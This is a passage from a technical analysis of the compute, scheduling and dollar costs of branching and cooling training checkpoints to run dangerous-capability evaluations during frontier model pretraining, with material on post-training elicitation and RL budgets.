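More than half of that compute goes to the last three probes, at 70, 80 and 90% of the run. Effective compute grows by only 14% from the first of these to the second, and by 12.5% from the second to the third. The largest relative gap under equal spacing is between the first two probes of the run, where effective compute doubles. Ten probes at a constant ratio of 1.25 would use slightly less compute, 46%, and would never leave a gap of more than 25%.

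The overhead of equal spacing also grows with the length of the run. If a developer tested at every additional $E_0$ of effective compute, a run to $20E_0$ would have nineteen probes and an overhead of 106%. Under a fourfold rule, the overhead stays below 15% for a run of any length.

The alternative that uses the most compute is to train a separate model from scratch for each test. Training one to the fourfold point takes 40% of the main run's compute, or 44% to match the branch, which trains a little further as it cools. The branch reaches the same point with 4.4%, a tenth as much, because it reuses the trunk's training. For the three triggers of the twofold rule, separate models would take at least 140% of the main run's compute, not counting any tuning of the smaller runs.

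In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Chinchilla models, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022 to work out how model size and data should grow together. They assumed four training lengths for each model size, at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. They estimated that training every model from scratch would take about $5.59\times10^{23}$ FLOP, while one long run per size with 10% cooldowns would take about $2.36\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or 42% as much.

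The method used here gives the same ratio. Four separate runs take $10+15+20+25=70$ units of compute. One full run and three extra cooldowns take

$$25+0.1\times(10+15+20)=29.5\text{ units},$$

which is again 42%. Both sides of this comparison are estimates, so the agreement checks the arithmetic and not the cost on real hardware.

In a smaller test on real hardware, Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 to 360 million parameters to 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, with 20% cooldowns, and recorded FLOP and GPU-hours. They report saving half of both. The calculated saving is 40% with cooldowns and exactly half with checkpoint averaging, which they also tried, so their figure may describe the averaging runs or be rounded.

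A developer with a cosine trunk can also branch from it instead of training separate models. The overhead formula still holds, because the learning rate does not affect the compute per step.

### Extra branches

The table for $G=10$ assumes one branch per trigger. The default recipe for the first probe needs three branches, with cooldowns of 10% and 20% on the planned final data and 10% on the trunk's data. If all three end at the same step, the 20% branch takes twice as much compute as either of the others. Under the fourfold rule, the first probe then takes 17.8% of the run's compute instead of 4.4%.

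Checking the recipe could take three times as much compute as the probe. Forking the branches earlier would avoid much of this, because a branch takes less compute early in a run. The same three branches forked at 10% of the run would take 4.4% in total, and adding one more branch at the trigger would bring the overhead to 8.9%. The early result may not hold at the trigger, so a developer would still want some sign there that the branch had cooled fully.

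The same rule applies to repeated and unscheduled branches. Redoing the fourfold probe because of a hardware fault or too short a cooldown adds roughly another 4.4%. An unscheduled cooldown at 30% of the run, started because an averaged checkpoint scored close to the warning level, adds 3.3%. If the policy counts the next interval from that early test, the scheduled probe at 40% is no longer needed and the total falls slightly. However, the finished model would then have 3.3 times the effective compute it had when the last probe forked, instead of 2.5 times.

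Late triggers increase the overhead as well as the danger. In the earlier example, a loss reading that was 2% too high delayed the fourfold test from 40% to 59% of the way through the run, which raised the branch's share of the run's compute from 4.4% to 6.6%.

### Compute, GPU-hours and dollars

One cooldown that takes a few percent of a frontier run could use about as much compute as the entire training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP according to Epoch AI. For a pretraining run of that size, the single fourfold probe in the $G=10$ example would take about $2.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, but labels the estimate as low-precision.

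The $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP figure is for a hypothetical trunk, because Grok 4's total may include reinforcement learning, which has no constant-rate trunk to branch from. Some closed models from 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4, but Epoch AI's list of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP includes none of them, and no well-documented estimate for one appears to be public. At fivefold growth a year, a run one year after Grok 4 would use $2.5\times10^{27}$ FLOP and its fourfold probe would use $1.1\times10^{26}$, so the percentage would stay the same.

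To turn FLOP into hours of chip time, divide by the chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations per second and so about $1.9\times10^{20}$ in a week. Their example has the chip working at full speed all week. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the calculation needs a utilization factor $u$, the share of the top speed that the chip achieves. For $F$ FLOP on chips with a top speed of $s$ operations per second,

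$$\text{GPU-hours}=\frac{F}{3600\,s\,u}.$$

The newer H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At an assumed 40% utilization, it performs $1.44\times10^{18}$ FLOP per hour, so the fourfold probe takes about 15.4 million GPU-hours.

Renting an H100 cost 2.95 dollars an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the probe costs about 46 million dollars. The table applies the same assumptions to the other options, for a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP that ends at $10E_0$ with 10% cooldowns.

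| Option | Extra FLOP | Million GPU-hours | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rule, one probe | $2.2\times10^{25}$ | 15 | 46 |
| Sixfold rule, one probe | $3.3\times10^{25}$ | 23 | 68 |
| Twofold rule, three probes | $7.8\times10^{25}$ | 54 | 159 |
| Separate model trained to $4E_0$ | $2.0\times10^{26}$ | 139 | 410 |
| Nine equally spaced probes | $2.5\times10^{26}$ | 174 | 512 |
| For comparison: the run itself | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | 347 | 1,024 |

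Prices vary a good deal with what the customer buys. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at 2.74 dollars an hour, while the median advertised price was 3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives an on-demand rate of 4.50 dollars from 1 October at Nebius, a company that rents out computing power. At these prices, the fourfold probe costs between 42 and 69 million dollars. Utilization has a similar effect. At 2.95 dollars an hour, the probe costs 61 million dollars with 30% utilization and 36 million with 50%.

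Newer chips might not make the probe cheaper. The B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit precision, but EconoTimes lists its rental price at $9.52, more than three times the H100's. At the same utilization, the probe would cost about $65 million.

The higher figures may be more accurate for a branch this large. Finishing it in ten days would take about 64,000 H100s, all connected by a fast network. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Elon Musk's remark that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large, well-connected ones. This is one buyer's impression, reported second-hand, but such a difference could easily fail to show up in general price indexes. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but it can't use them for other work while the branch runs.

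The probe is small compared with a large developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could supply the probe's 15.4 million GPU-hours in about nine hours. The probe would occupy the largest single data center for about a day and a half, based on Lee's (2025) calculation of what that site could train in a month, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the probe's $46 million cost is about half a percent of that.

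Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If that proportion held, the fourfold rule's overhead of 4.4% of the final run would be about 0.4% of the research compute budget, and the twofold rule's 15.6% would be about 1.6%. The estimate covers one company in one year, and these percentages of the budget would be proportionally higher for a developer that spends a larger share on final runs.

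## Fitting the branches into a running cluster

A branch uses the same compute whether it runs on the whole training cluster or on a tenth of it, but on a tenth, the cooldown takes ten times as long while the trunk keeps training. By the time the testers report, the trunk may be far ahead of the model they tested. That delay can matter more than the few percent of extra compute.

### How far the trunk gets before the result

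It helps to measure progress in trunk-days, where one trunk-day is the training that the whole cluster completes in a day. Suppose the trunk has used $F$ trunk-days at the fork, and a share $s$ of the cluster then runs the branch. The branch needs $dF$ trunk-days of compute, so it takes $dF/s$ days. The rest of the cluster advances the trunk by $(1-s)\,dF/s$ in that time, so during the cooldown the trunk grows by a factor of

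$$1+\frac{d\,(1-s)}{s}.$$

With $d=0.111$, this factor is 1.11 if the branch gets half the cluster, 1.33 if it gets a quarter and 2.0 if it gets a tenth. If elicitation, tests and the decision take another $e$ days, with the trunk back at full speed, the run-ahead is

$$\rho=1+\frac{d\,(1-s)}{s}+\frac{e}{F}.$$

For example, a run that would last 90 days on the whole cluster and end at $10E_0$ reaches the fourfold trigger on day 36. A 10% cooldown from there takes 4 trunk-days. Assume the evaluation takes 14 days on other machines.

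| Option | Cooldown, days | Result arrives on day | Trunk-days by then | Run-ahead | Run ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the trunk for the cooldown | 4 | 54 | 50 | 1.39 | 94 |
| Half the cluster | 8 | 58 | 54 | 1.50 | 94 |
| A quarter | 16 | 66 | 62 | 1.72 | 94 |
| A tenth | 40 | 90 | 86 | 2.39 | 94 |
| Separate machines, half the cluster's size | 8 | 58 | 58 | 1.61 | 90 |
| Separate machines, a tenth of its size | 40 | 90 | 90 | 2.50 | 90 |
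| Pause for the cooldown and the evaluation | 4 | 54 | 36 | 1.00 | 108 |

Pausing the trunk for the cooldown is better than any split in this calculation. The result arrives earliest, when the trunk has advanced least, and the run still ends on day 94 because the branch uses 4 trunk-days of compute however the developer divides the cluster. If the branch gets a tenth of the cluster, its result arrives when the trunk is already in its own final cooldown, so the developer gains little by running the branch instead of waiting for the finished model.

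Pausing the trunk during the evaluation too would keep it from running ahead at all, but the cluster would stand idle for 14 days unless the developer had other work ready for the chips. The idle time equals 15.6% of the run's compute, 3.5 times as much as the cooldown uses. For the run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP priced earlier at about a billion dollars, it would cost about 159 million dollars.

Running the cooldown on separate research machines lets the trunk continue at full speed, so the run ends on time but the trunk gets further ahead. If those machines have $q$ times the training cluster's capacity, the trunk grows by a factor of $1+d/q$ during the cooldown. To keep the run-ahead at 1.5 in the example, they would need as much capacity as the whole training cluster. They would also need the same protection against theft, since they would hold a copy of the weights.

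ByteDance already tests checkpoints on separate machines, though for quality rather than danger. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,589 such evaluations in 30 days across 19 pretraining tasks, which uncovered 156 serious regressions. The machines were often in other data centers, and slow data transfers delayed the results while training continued on faulty models. The delays wasted about 2.6 million GPU-hours, nearly half of the 5.5 million that the evaluations would otherwise have saved. ByteDance can use older chips for this because the tests only run the model. A cooldown is training and needs fast, well-connected chips, so it makes sense to cool the branch on the training cluster and test it elsewhere.

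### Choosing the share and the fork date from the buffer

The run-ahead has to stay inside the safety buffer. With trigger ratio $r$ and buffer $B$, the condition derived earlier was $r\rho\le B$. Inserting the formula for $\rho$ and solving for the branch's share of the cluster gives

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{d}{B/r-1-e/F+d}.$$

With the fourfold ratio and sixfold buffer of Anthropic's first policy, the run-ahead can be at most 1.5, and the branch in the example needs half the cluster. The required share changes with the length of the cooldown and of the evaluation:

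| Evaluation | 5% cooldown | 10% cooldown | 20% cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 27% | 45% |
| 14 days | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 18 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shortening the evaluation by a week nearly halves the share that a 10% cooldown needs. If the evaluation takes more than 18 days, no share is large enough, and the trunk has to pause for part of the evaluation as well.

Early triggers are harder to fit in, because the same 14 days are a larger fraction of the training done so far. In a 90-day run that ends at $20E_0$, the first fourfold trigger falls on day 18, and the trunk can advance by only 9 trunk-days before the result is available. The developer would have to pause the trunk for the cooldown and then for 5 days of the evaluation.

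A twofold rule with the same buffer allows a run-ahead of 3. The result should also arrive before the next trigger so that two evaluations don't overlap, which requires $\rho\le r$. In the run to $10E_0$, the first twofold trigger also falls on day 18. A branch on a twelfth of the cluster would stay within the buffer, but the branch needs a third of the cluster to finish before the second trigger.

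A developer that cannot spare enough chips can fork before the trigger. Let $F_0$ be the point where the new run matches the effective compute of the last evaluated model, which is day 9 in the example. The buffer runs out at $BF_0$, or 54 trunk-days, so the latest safe fork is at

$$F=\frac{BF_0-e}{1+d\,(1-s)/s}.$$

That is day 36 with half the cluster, day 30 with a quarter and day 20 with a tenth.

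The drawback is that the testers get a weaker model. The branch from day 20 ends with 22 trunk-days of training, or about $2.5E_0$, while a branch from day 36 would end with 40, or $4.4E_0$. The developer has to extrapolate to estimate the later model's score. Suppose the last evaluated model scored 10% on a hazard test and the early branch scores 23%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, each doubling adds about 10 points, and the later branch would score about 31%. But the developer can't check that assumption with only two scores, because a line fits any two points, and some abilities appear abruptly.

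It is safer to count the next fourfold interval from the early fork. The next trigger then falls at 80 trunk-days, one day before the final cooldown begins, so the finished model can serve as the second probe.

All of these dates depend on $B$, which has no well-established value. With a fivefold buffer, the limit in the example would be 45 trunk-days, and pausing the trunk for the cooldown alone would not be enough.

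The dates also depend on the trunk's efficiency staying constant while the testers work. If the developer switched to better data during that time and efficiency rose by 20%, a run-ahead of 1.5 in FLOP would become 1.8 in effective compute. A developer with little buffer should avoid changing the trunk's data until the result is in.

### Batch size on fewer or more chips

When a developer splits the cluster, the trunk and the branch should both keep the original batch size, because batch size affects how much noise the cooldown has to remove. On half the chips, each chip then processes twice as many tokens before every weight update. If the 1.67 million steps in the earlier example took 90 days, each step would take about 4.7 seconds on the whole cluster, 9.3 on half of it and 47 on a tenth.

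A branch should keep the trunk's batch size even when it runs on fewer chips, since otherwise it would differ from the trunk in more than its learning rate. A smaller batch can look attractive there because Liu and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of tokens, smaller batches gave better models. They chose 512 sequences over 256 only because the smaller batch would have used their chips inefficiently. To suit the machines available, they changed how the computation was spread across the chips but left the batch size and learning rate alone, which is a good rule for branches.

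A small share of a cluster usually has enough memory to run a branch. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs and also on 512, about 4% as many. Their analysis suggests that using fewer GPUs need not reduce the speed of each one, because each has more tokens to process and so more computation to do while it waits for data from the others.

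Adding chips to finish a cooldown sooner is harder because the steps have to run one after another. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani et al., 2025) reduces the number of steps by increasing the batch size during training. Whenever the usual schedule would halve the learning rate, *Seesaw* divides it by $\sqrt2$ and doubles the batch size. Models of 150 to 600 million parameters matched an ordinary cosine run at equal FLOP with about 36% fewer steps. By the same theory, a linear cooldown could use half as many steps and a $1-\sqrt{x}$ cooldown a third as many, although the experiments covered only whole cosine runs.

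The total computation stays the same, so this saves time only if the developer can borrow chips from outside the training cluster. It also fails beyond the critical batch size, where larger batches start to waste data. With their 150-million-parameter model, quadrupling the batch from 256 to 1,024 sequences raised the final loss of the ordinary cosine run from 3.04 to 3.12. This 2.8% increase exceeds the 2% error that delayed the fourfold trigger in the earlier example. A developer whose trunk already trains near the critical batch size should therefore not use this method to speed up a probe.

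### Storage, restarts and failures

A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 15 terabytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights in a common training setup, and 12 for a more precise copy of them and the optimizer's running averages, which adds up to 14 terabytes. MLCommons, a consortium that runs hardware benchmarks, gives 15 terabytes, of which 13.2 are optimizer state. OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports file systems for large computers, lists 18 terabytes for the same benchmark.

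At any of these sizes, saving the checkpoint is quick. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs and found that even trillion-parameter models need only a few hundred gigabytes per second of checkpoint bandwidth. At 300 gigabytes per second, a 15-terabyte checkpoint takes 50 seconds to save. The Aurora supercomputer is faster still. It wrote a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*.

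The trunk already saves checkpoints in case of failures, so the developer only has to keep the one a probe needs. Keeping twenty checkpoints would take 300 terabytes, 5% of the size of the 6-petabyte training set for one ByteDance model that Chen and colleagues studied.

Moving a checkpoint to another data center is slower. Chen and colleagues found that a single task often got less than one gigabyte per second between sites, and at that speed 15 terabytes take more than four hours. Scheduled probes have an advantage because the developer knows their dates in advance. ByteDance starts copying a scheduled checkpoint as soon as the training system begins to save it, and gives urgent evaluations priority on the network. Together, these measures cut the average time to assemble a checkpoint at the other site by 76%.

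Stopping and starting jobs takes little time compared with a cooldown of several days. One of the ByteDance jobs took 751 seconds to start, including 300 to download the checkpoint. Pausing the trunk to run a branch requires two such starts, one for the branch and one for the trunk afterwards, which together take about 25 minutes. To split the cluster without an extra interruption, the developer can wait until a fault forces a restart. ByteDance's training system handles some code changes this way (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*).

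Hardware failures take up little time on clusters of moderate size. Wan and colleagues kept a job on 9,600 GPUs training productively 97% of the time over three months. Faults and deliberate changes split another job, on 1,000 GPUs, into 28 runs over ten days. If each restart took 751 seconds, restarts would take up 2.4% of the time, or less than five hours over an eight-day cooldown.

On the largest clusters, frequent failures can make splitting the cluster better than pausing the main run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that Meta's training was productive 95 to 97% of the time on about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs training synchronously, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10, which left 44% of the time for training. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, each half of such a cluster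 would fail every 36 minutes. Even with the same 10-minute recovery, each half would train for 72% of the time, so the two halves together would complete more work than the full cluster running as one.

Meta divided the cluster into replicas, each with a copy of the model and its own portion of the data, so that a fault stops only one of them. This raised productive time to 80%. A developer could use the same mechanism to release a few replicas for a branch without stopping the trunk. Meta built it for short absences, though, and the trunk trains on less data per step while replicas are missing. For a cooldown of several days, the remaining replicas would have to process extra data to keep the batch size constant.

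### When to fork outside the schedule

Scheduled triggers are based on compute, so they can miss a change that makes the model more capable with little extra training. A developer should add a fork when the training data changes substantially, and when there is a jump in a signal that takes little compute to measure, such as the score of an averaged checkpoint. After a jump, pausing the trunk for the cooldown is safer because the safety buffer is based on capability growing at a predictable rate.

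Developers usually know about data changes well in advance. Wan and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which developers train on broad text, then on a mix with more science, code and mathematics, then on long documents, and sometimes finish with annealing. The science and long-document stages are good times for a probe because they may improve technical knowledge and the ability to carry out long tasks.

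The best time to fork is just before the data change, with the new data included in the branch's cooldown so that the branch trains on it before the trunk does.

Liu and colleagues used a similar method to choose their data. They took a checkpoint from 3.8 trillion tokens, well before the planned switch at about 6 trillion, and continued it on eight different mixtures for 210 billion tokens each. Only the added mathematics data gave a clear improvement, and only on one of two test suites. The eight branches used about 1.7 trillion tokens, equal to 16% of the model's pretraining tokens. The team accepted this overhead to answer a question about quality, and it is larger than the 4.4% that a fourfold rule adds to the run to $10E_0$.

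ByteDance prioritizes evaluations after a loss spike or abnormal gradients, because the model may be damaged. A damaged model can get a misleadingly low score on a hazard test, so a safety probe should start from a checkpoint saved before the spike or wait until the trunk has recovered.

Developers can also cool an older checkpoint, as *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* notes. If a signal that takes little compute to measure jumps on day 50, the developer should cool a branch from the newest checkpoint first, because whether the trunk can continue depends on that result. A second branch from day 40 can later show whether the ability was already present then. If someone steals a checkpoint, the developer can cool its own copy to see what the thief could make from it.

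### Recognising a badly scheduled probe

A probe is badly scheduled if its result arrives too late to affect the decision it was meant for. By then the trunk may have passed the next trigger or the end of the buffer, or begun its final cooldown. The developer can usually predict this by updating the expected run-ahead every day. Suppose the branch on half the cluster should finish in 8 days but is only half finished by then. At that rate the cooldown will take 16 days, and the result will arrive at 58 trunk-days, 4 past the limit. The developer still has time to pause the trunk for 4 days of the evaluation.

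A result can also go out of date while the run-ahead is still within its limit. The developer can check for this by testing a new averaged checkpoint on the day the result arrives and comparing it with one from the time of the fork. Suppose the cooled branch scored 40%, the warning level is 50%, and the averaged checkpoint's score has risen by 12 points since the fork. A branch cooled from the current trunk would probably reach the warning level, so the developer should pause the trunk until they have tested a new probe.

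Probes can also come so close together that the testers are still working on one branch when the next is ready. The developer should then first try to shorten the evaluation or give the cooldown more chips. Skipping a probe would turn a twofold rule into a fourfold one for that interval and halve the permitted run-ahead.

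## Turning a cooled checkpoint into a dangerous-capability result

A cooled branch still needs post-training before dangerous-capability tests on it are very informative. Light post-training takes about a tenth of the cooldown's compute, but using as much reinforcement learning as one developer reportedly does would take ten times the cooldown's compute. The serious weakness of light post-training is that the released model's most dangerous abilities may come from training that the probe left out.

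### What the branch still needs

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and minimizing refusals in its comprehensive tests. This takes very little compute. In the worked example with 50 billion active parameters, the branch has trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens by the end of its cooldown. Fine-tuning it on another 10 billion, an assumed amount, would take $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.07% of the compute the branch has already used.

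The next step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Developers rely on RL for long tasks, so it probably matters for hazards such as breaking into a network. The compute for RL is also the most uncertain item in the budget.

The model then needs a scaffold, a program that connects it to tools such as a terminal or a web browser and feeds the results back to it. A scaffold requires no training but can greatly change the result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, found that cost and accuracy both differed drastically between scaffolds. On eight of its nine benchmarks, the most expensive model was not among the best combinations of accuracy and cost, so spending more does not guarantee better elicitation. Agents also often ran into bugs in the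 scaffold or the benchmark. In a hazard score, a failure caused by such a bug is indistinguishable from a lack of ability, so testers have to read the transcripts of failed attempts.

### Anthropic's 1% rule

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model needed stronger protection if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Post-training included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompting. The 1% described what someone with stolen weights might do, and Anthropic noted that a thief could almost certainly remove the model's refusals within the same budget. Testers would have to spend a similar amount to check whether a model met this condition, and Anthropic's later changelog describes the rule simply as using 1% of compute for elicitation.

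Anthropic dropped the percentage in October 2024. Its testers would instead match the effort expected of potential attackers because, according to the changelog, specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic's current policy doesn't set a percentage either.

A thief does not get richer when the developer trains a larger model, so a percentage of training cost is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. But a general promise to match attackers is harder for an outsider to check, because it depends on the developer's own view of who the attackers are. For a probe, 1% remains a convenient definition of light post-training. If the developer sets elicitation at 1% of the branch's compute, and the cooldown used 10%, elicitation takes a tenth as much compute as the cooldown.

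### Automated tests and human trials

Automated tests suit a probe because the developer can run the same ones at every trigger. The price of running them on agents varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports an average of $13 per run for its cheapest benchmark, a set of scientific programming tasks. The same team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a benchmark of web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost $163, and single tasks cost between 8 cents and $32.

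These tests are still inexpensive with newer models. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports prices for 300 web tasks, including retries but not hosting the test websites. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $800 in the GenericAgent framework, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $386 in Claude Code, and GPT 6.1 Sol cost $166 in Codex. These are prices for outside customers on harmless tasks. A developer testing its own model would pay only for the chips, but a hazard test that runs for days could cost far more per task.

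Running 20 test suites five times each would cost a developer about $16,000 at $163 a run, or $2 million at a generous $20,000 a run. Published costs can be badly wrong, however. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run from the tokens used and got $42, compared with a listed cost of $489. Even if the $2 million were too low by the same factor of 11.7, the tests would cost $23 million, about half as much as the cooldown.

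A developer therefore has little reason to save money by running fewer tasks. On 50 independent tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard error of 10 points, so the developer could easily miss a real increase of 10 points. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes another saving, a predictor that stops an agent's attempt once its outcome looks clear. The predictor preserved the success rates of agents that were not in its training data. But a newly dangerous model might succeed late in an attempt where earlier models had always failed, and stopping early would then hide the change that the probe is meant to detect.

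Human trials are much harder to repeat. In 2023 Anthropic expected red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. That estimate was for testing a finished model's safeguards, but red-teaming a branch would involve similar work. Anthropic also suggested controlled uplift trials, which compare people who have access to the model with similarly skilled people who don't.

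A trial needs about 80 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Running a trial at each of three triggers under a twofold rule would require nearly 500 people. The developer could not simply invite the same people back, because they would have learned from the first trial.

A better use of a human trial is to calibrate the automated tests. The developer runs the trial once on a finished model and records that model's automated scores. At later triggers, it repeats only the automated tests, and calls in experts or starts a new trial if the scores approach those of a model that gave real uplift. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed developers to run harder tests only if simpler ones showed warning signs. Automated scores can become less reliable predictors of trial results as models change, so the developer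 should repeat the calibration at least once per model generation.

### A budget for one fourfold probe

The budget below is for the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run priced earlier at about $1.02 billion. By the end of a 10% cooldown from the fourfold trigger, the branch has used $2.2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, worth $455 million. That total includes the main run's training up to the trigger, so only the cooldown is an added cost.

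How much RL to add is a guess, so the three columns assume RL equal to 1, 10 and 100% of the branch's compute. RL probably added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. At the high end, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and a weak source, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor increased its RL 20-fold and used more compute after pretraining than during it. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

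| Item | RL at 1% | RL at 10% | RL at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| RL | 4.6 | 45.5 | 455.2 |
| Automated tests | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Staff | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 54 | 95 | 505 |
| Share of the run's cost | 5.3% | 9.3% | 49% |

The fine-tuning line uses the 0.07% from the smaller example. The staff line assumes 30 people for a month at $50,000 each. The month comes from Anthropic's 2024 target for completing the tests and the decision. No developer appears to have published the staff cost of such a round of tests. Human trials are not included.

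With light RL, the cooldown makes up 84% of the total. With RL at 100% of the branch's compute, RL makes up 90%. The two are equal when RL takes 10% of the branch's compute, the same share as the cooldown. RL might overtake the cooldown at a lower share, because it spends much of its compute generating the model's attempts, which tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. At 20% utilization instead of 40%, RL would need twice as many chip-hours and overtake the cooldown at 5%.

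The earlier evidence on fine-tuning is a reason to fine-tune and test an uncooled trunk checkpoint as well. Doing so would add about $6 million in the first column and more than $400 million in the third.

Heavy RL also takes too long. In the 90-day run used for scheduling, the branch has used the equivalent of 40 days of training on the whole cluster by the end of the cooldown. Using the same amount of compute for RL would occupy the whole cluster for another 40 days. With a sixfold buffer, the trunk can advance by only 18 days' worth of training before the result is due, so the developer would have to pause the trunk for most of those 40 days. RL with 10% of that compute would take 4 days, the same as the cooldown.

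### When RL supplies the dangerous ability

The main objection to a probe with light post-training is that it may pass a checkpoint whose released version would fail. Suppose the warning level is 50% on a hacking test. The probe scores 30%, so training continues on the trunk, but months later the finished model scores 60% after a long RL run. The probe worked as designed, but its score wrongly suggested that the released model would stay below the warning level.

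It is realistic to worry that tests on a cooled checkpoint will miss capabilities added by later RL and fine-tuning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major capability gains of the preceding months to increases in RL compute. In 2023, Anthropic knew that mid-training tests come before the full fine-tuning stages. It promised to do some fine-tuning for these tests, relied on the safety buffer to cover the rest, and said it might move to full fine-tuning at higher levels of risk.

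How serious a miss is depends on who could do the missing RL. A thief who would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to bring out an ability is a much smaller concern than one who could do it for a few million. The developer will do the RL anyway and should test the result before release, but by then it will have lost most of the early warning the probe was meant to provide.

How much a light probe misses also depends on what RL does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL helps mainly by enabling models to make productive use of longer outputs. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes roughly 10,000 times more RL compute. If Ord is right, a small amount of RL and a generous limit on output length would recover much of the capability that the probe lacks. Epoch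 AI considers the data on RL scaling thin, so the argument is a reason to let the probe produce longer outputs but doesn't justify assuming that the gap is small.

The most useful controlled experiments come from Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and varied the amounts of pretraining on general web text, further pretraining on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, and RL on problems with checkable answers.

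Later stages often mattered more than additional general pretraining. With the same fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 6.0% on school mathematics problems without the mathematics stage and 21.0% with a 50-billion-token mathematics stage that included some general text. The fine-tuned model gained little from general pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens. Its mathematics score, based on the majority answer from 16 attempts, rose from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion.

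The benefit of RL also depended on the earlier stages. Without the mathematics stage, RL could leave a model worse on several measures than fine-tuning alone, and RL helped more as the team added mathematics data. A probe cooled on the trunk's general mixture could therefore show almost no gain from RL shortly before a change of data makes RL effective. This is another reason to cool the branch on the planned final mixture.

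Qi and colleagues also found that long RL mainly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve. With more than four passes over the RL data, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell, while the share of correct answers kept rising on problems the model could solve. Testers can therefore look for hidden abilities without much compute by letting the lightly trained probe attempt each task many times and treating even one success as a warning.

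The results support that method. In each of the five models with published figures for both stages, the fine-tuned version solved more mathematics problems in 16 attempts than the RL version did in one (47.6% against 27.8% for the largest model). But RL also raised the success rate over 16 attempts, to 58.4% in that model, so repeated attempts with the fine-tuned version do not give an upper limit on what RL can achieve. On a long task, a lightly trained model might fail all of 100 attempts. In biology, it may also be impossible to tell without a laboratory which of 16 plausible answers is correct.

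### What a fixed recipe can still show

Defenders of light post-training can reply that a probe does not have to reproduce the released model. If the developer applies the same recipe at every trigger, a higher score still shows that the checkpoint has improved. The results in *EvoLM* can test this claim. All five models in the table went through the same mathematics stage, and each score is the percentage of mathematics problems the model solved in one attempt.

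| Parameters and general pretraining | After fine-tuning | After RL as well | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion tokens | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
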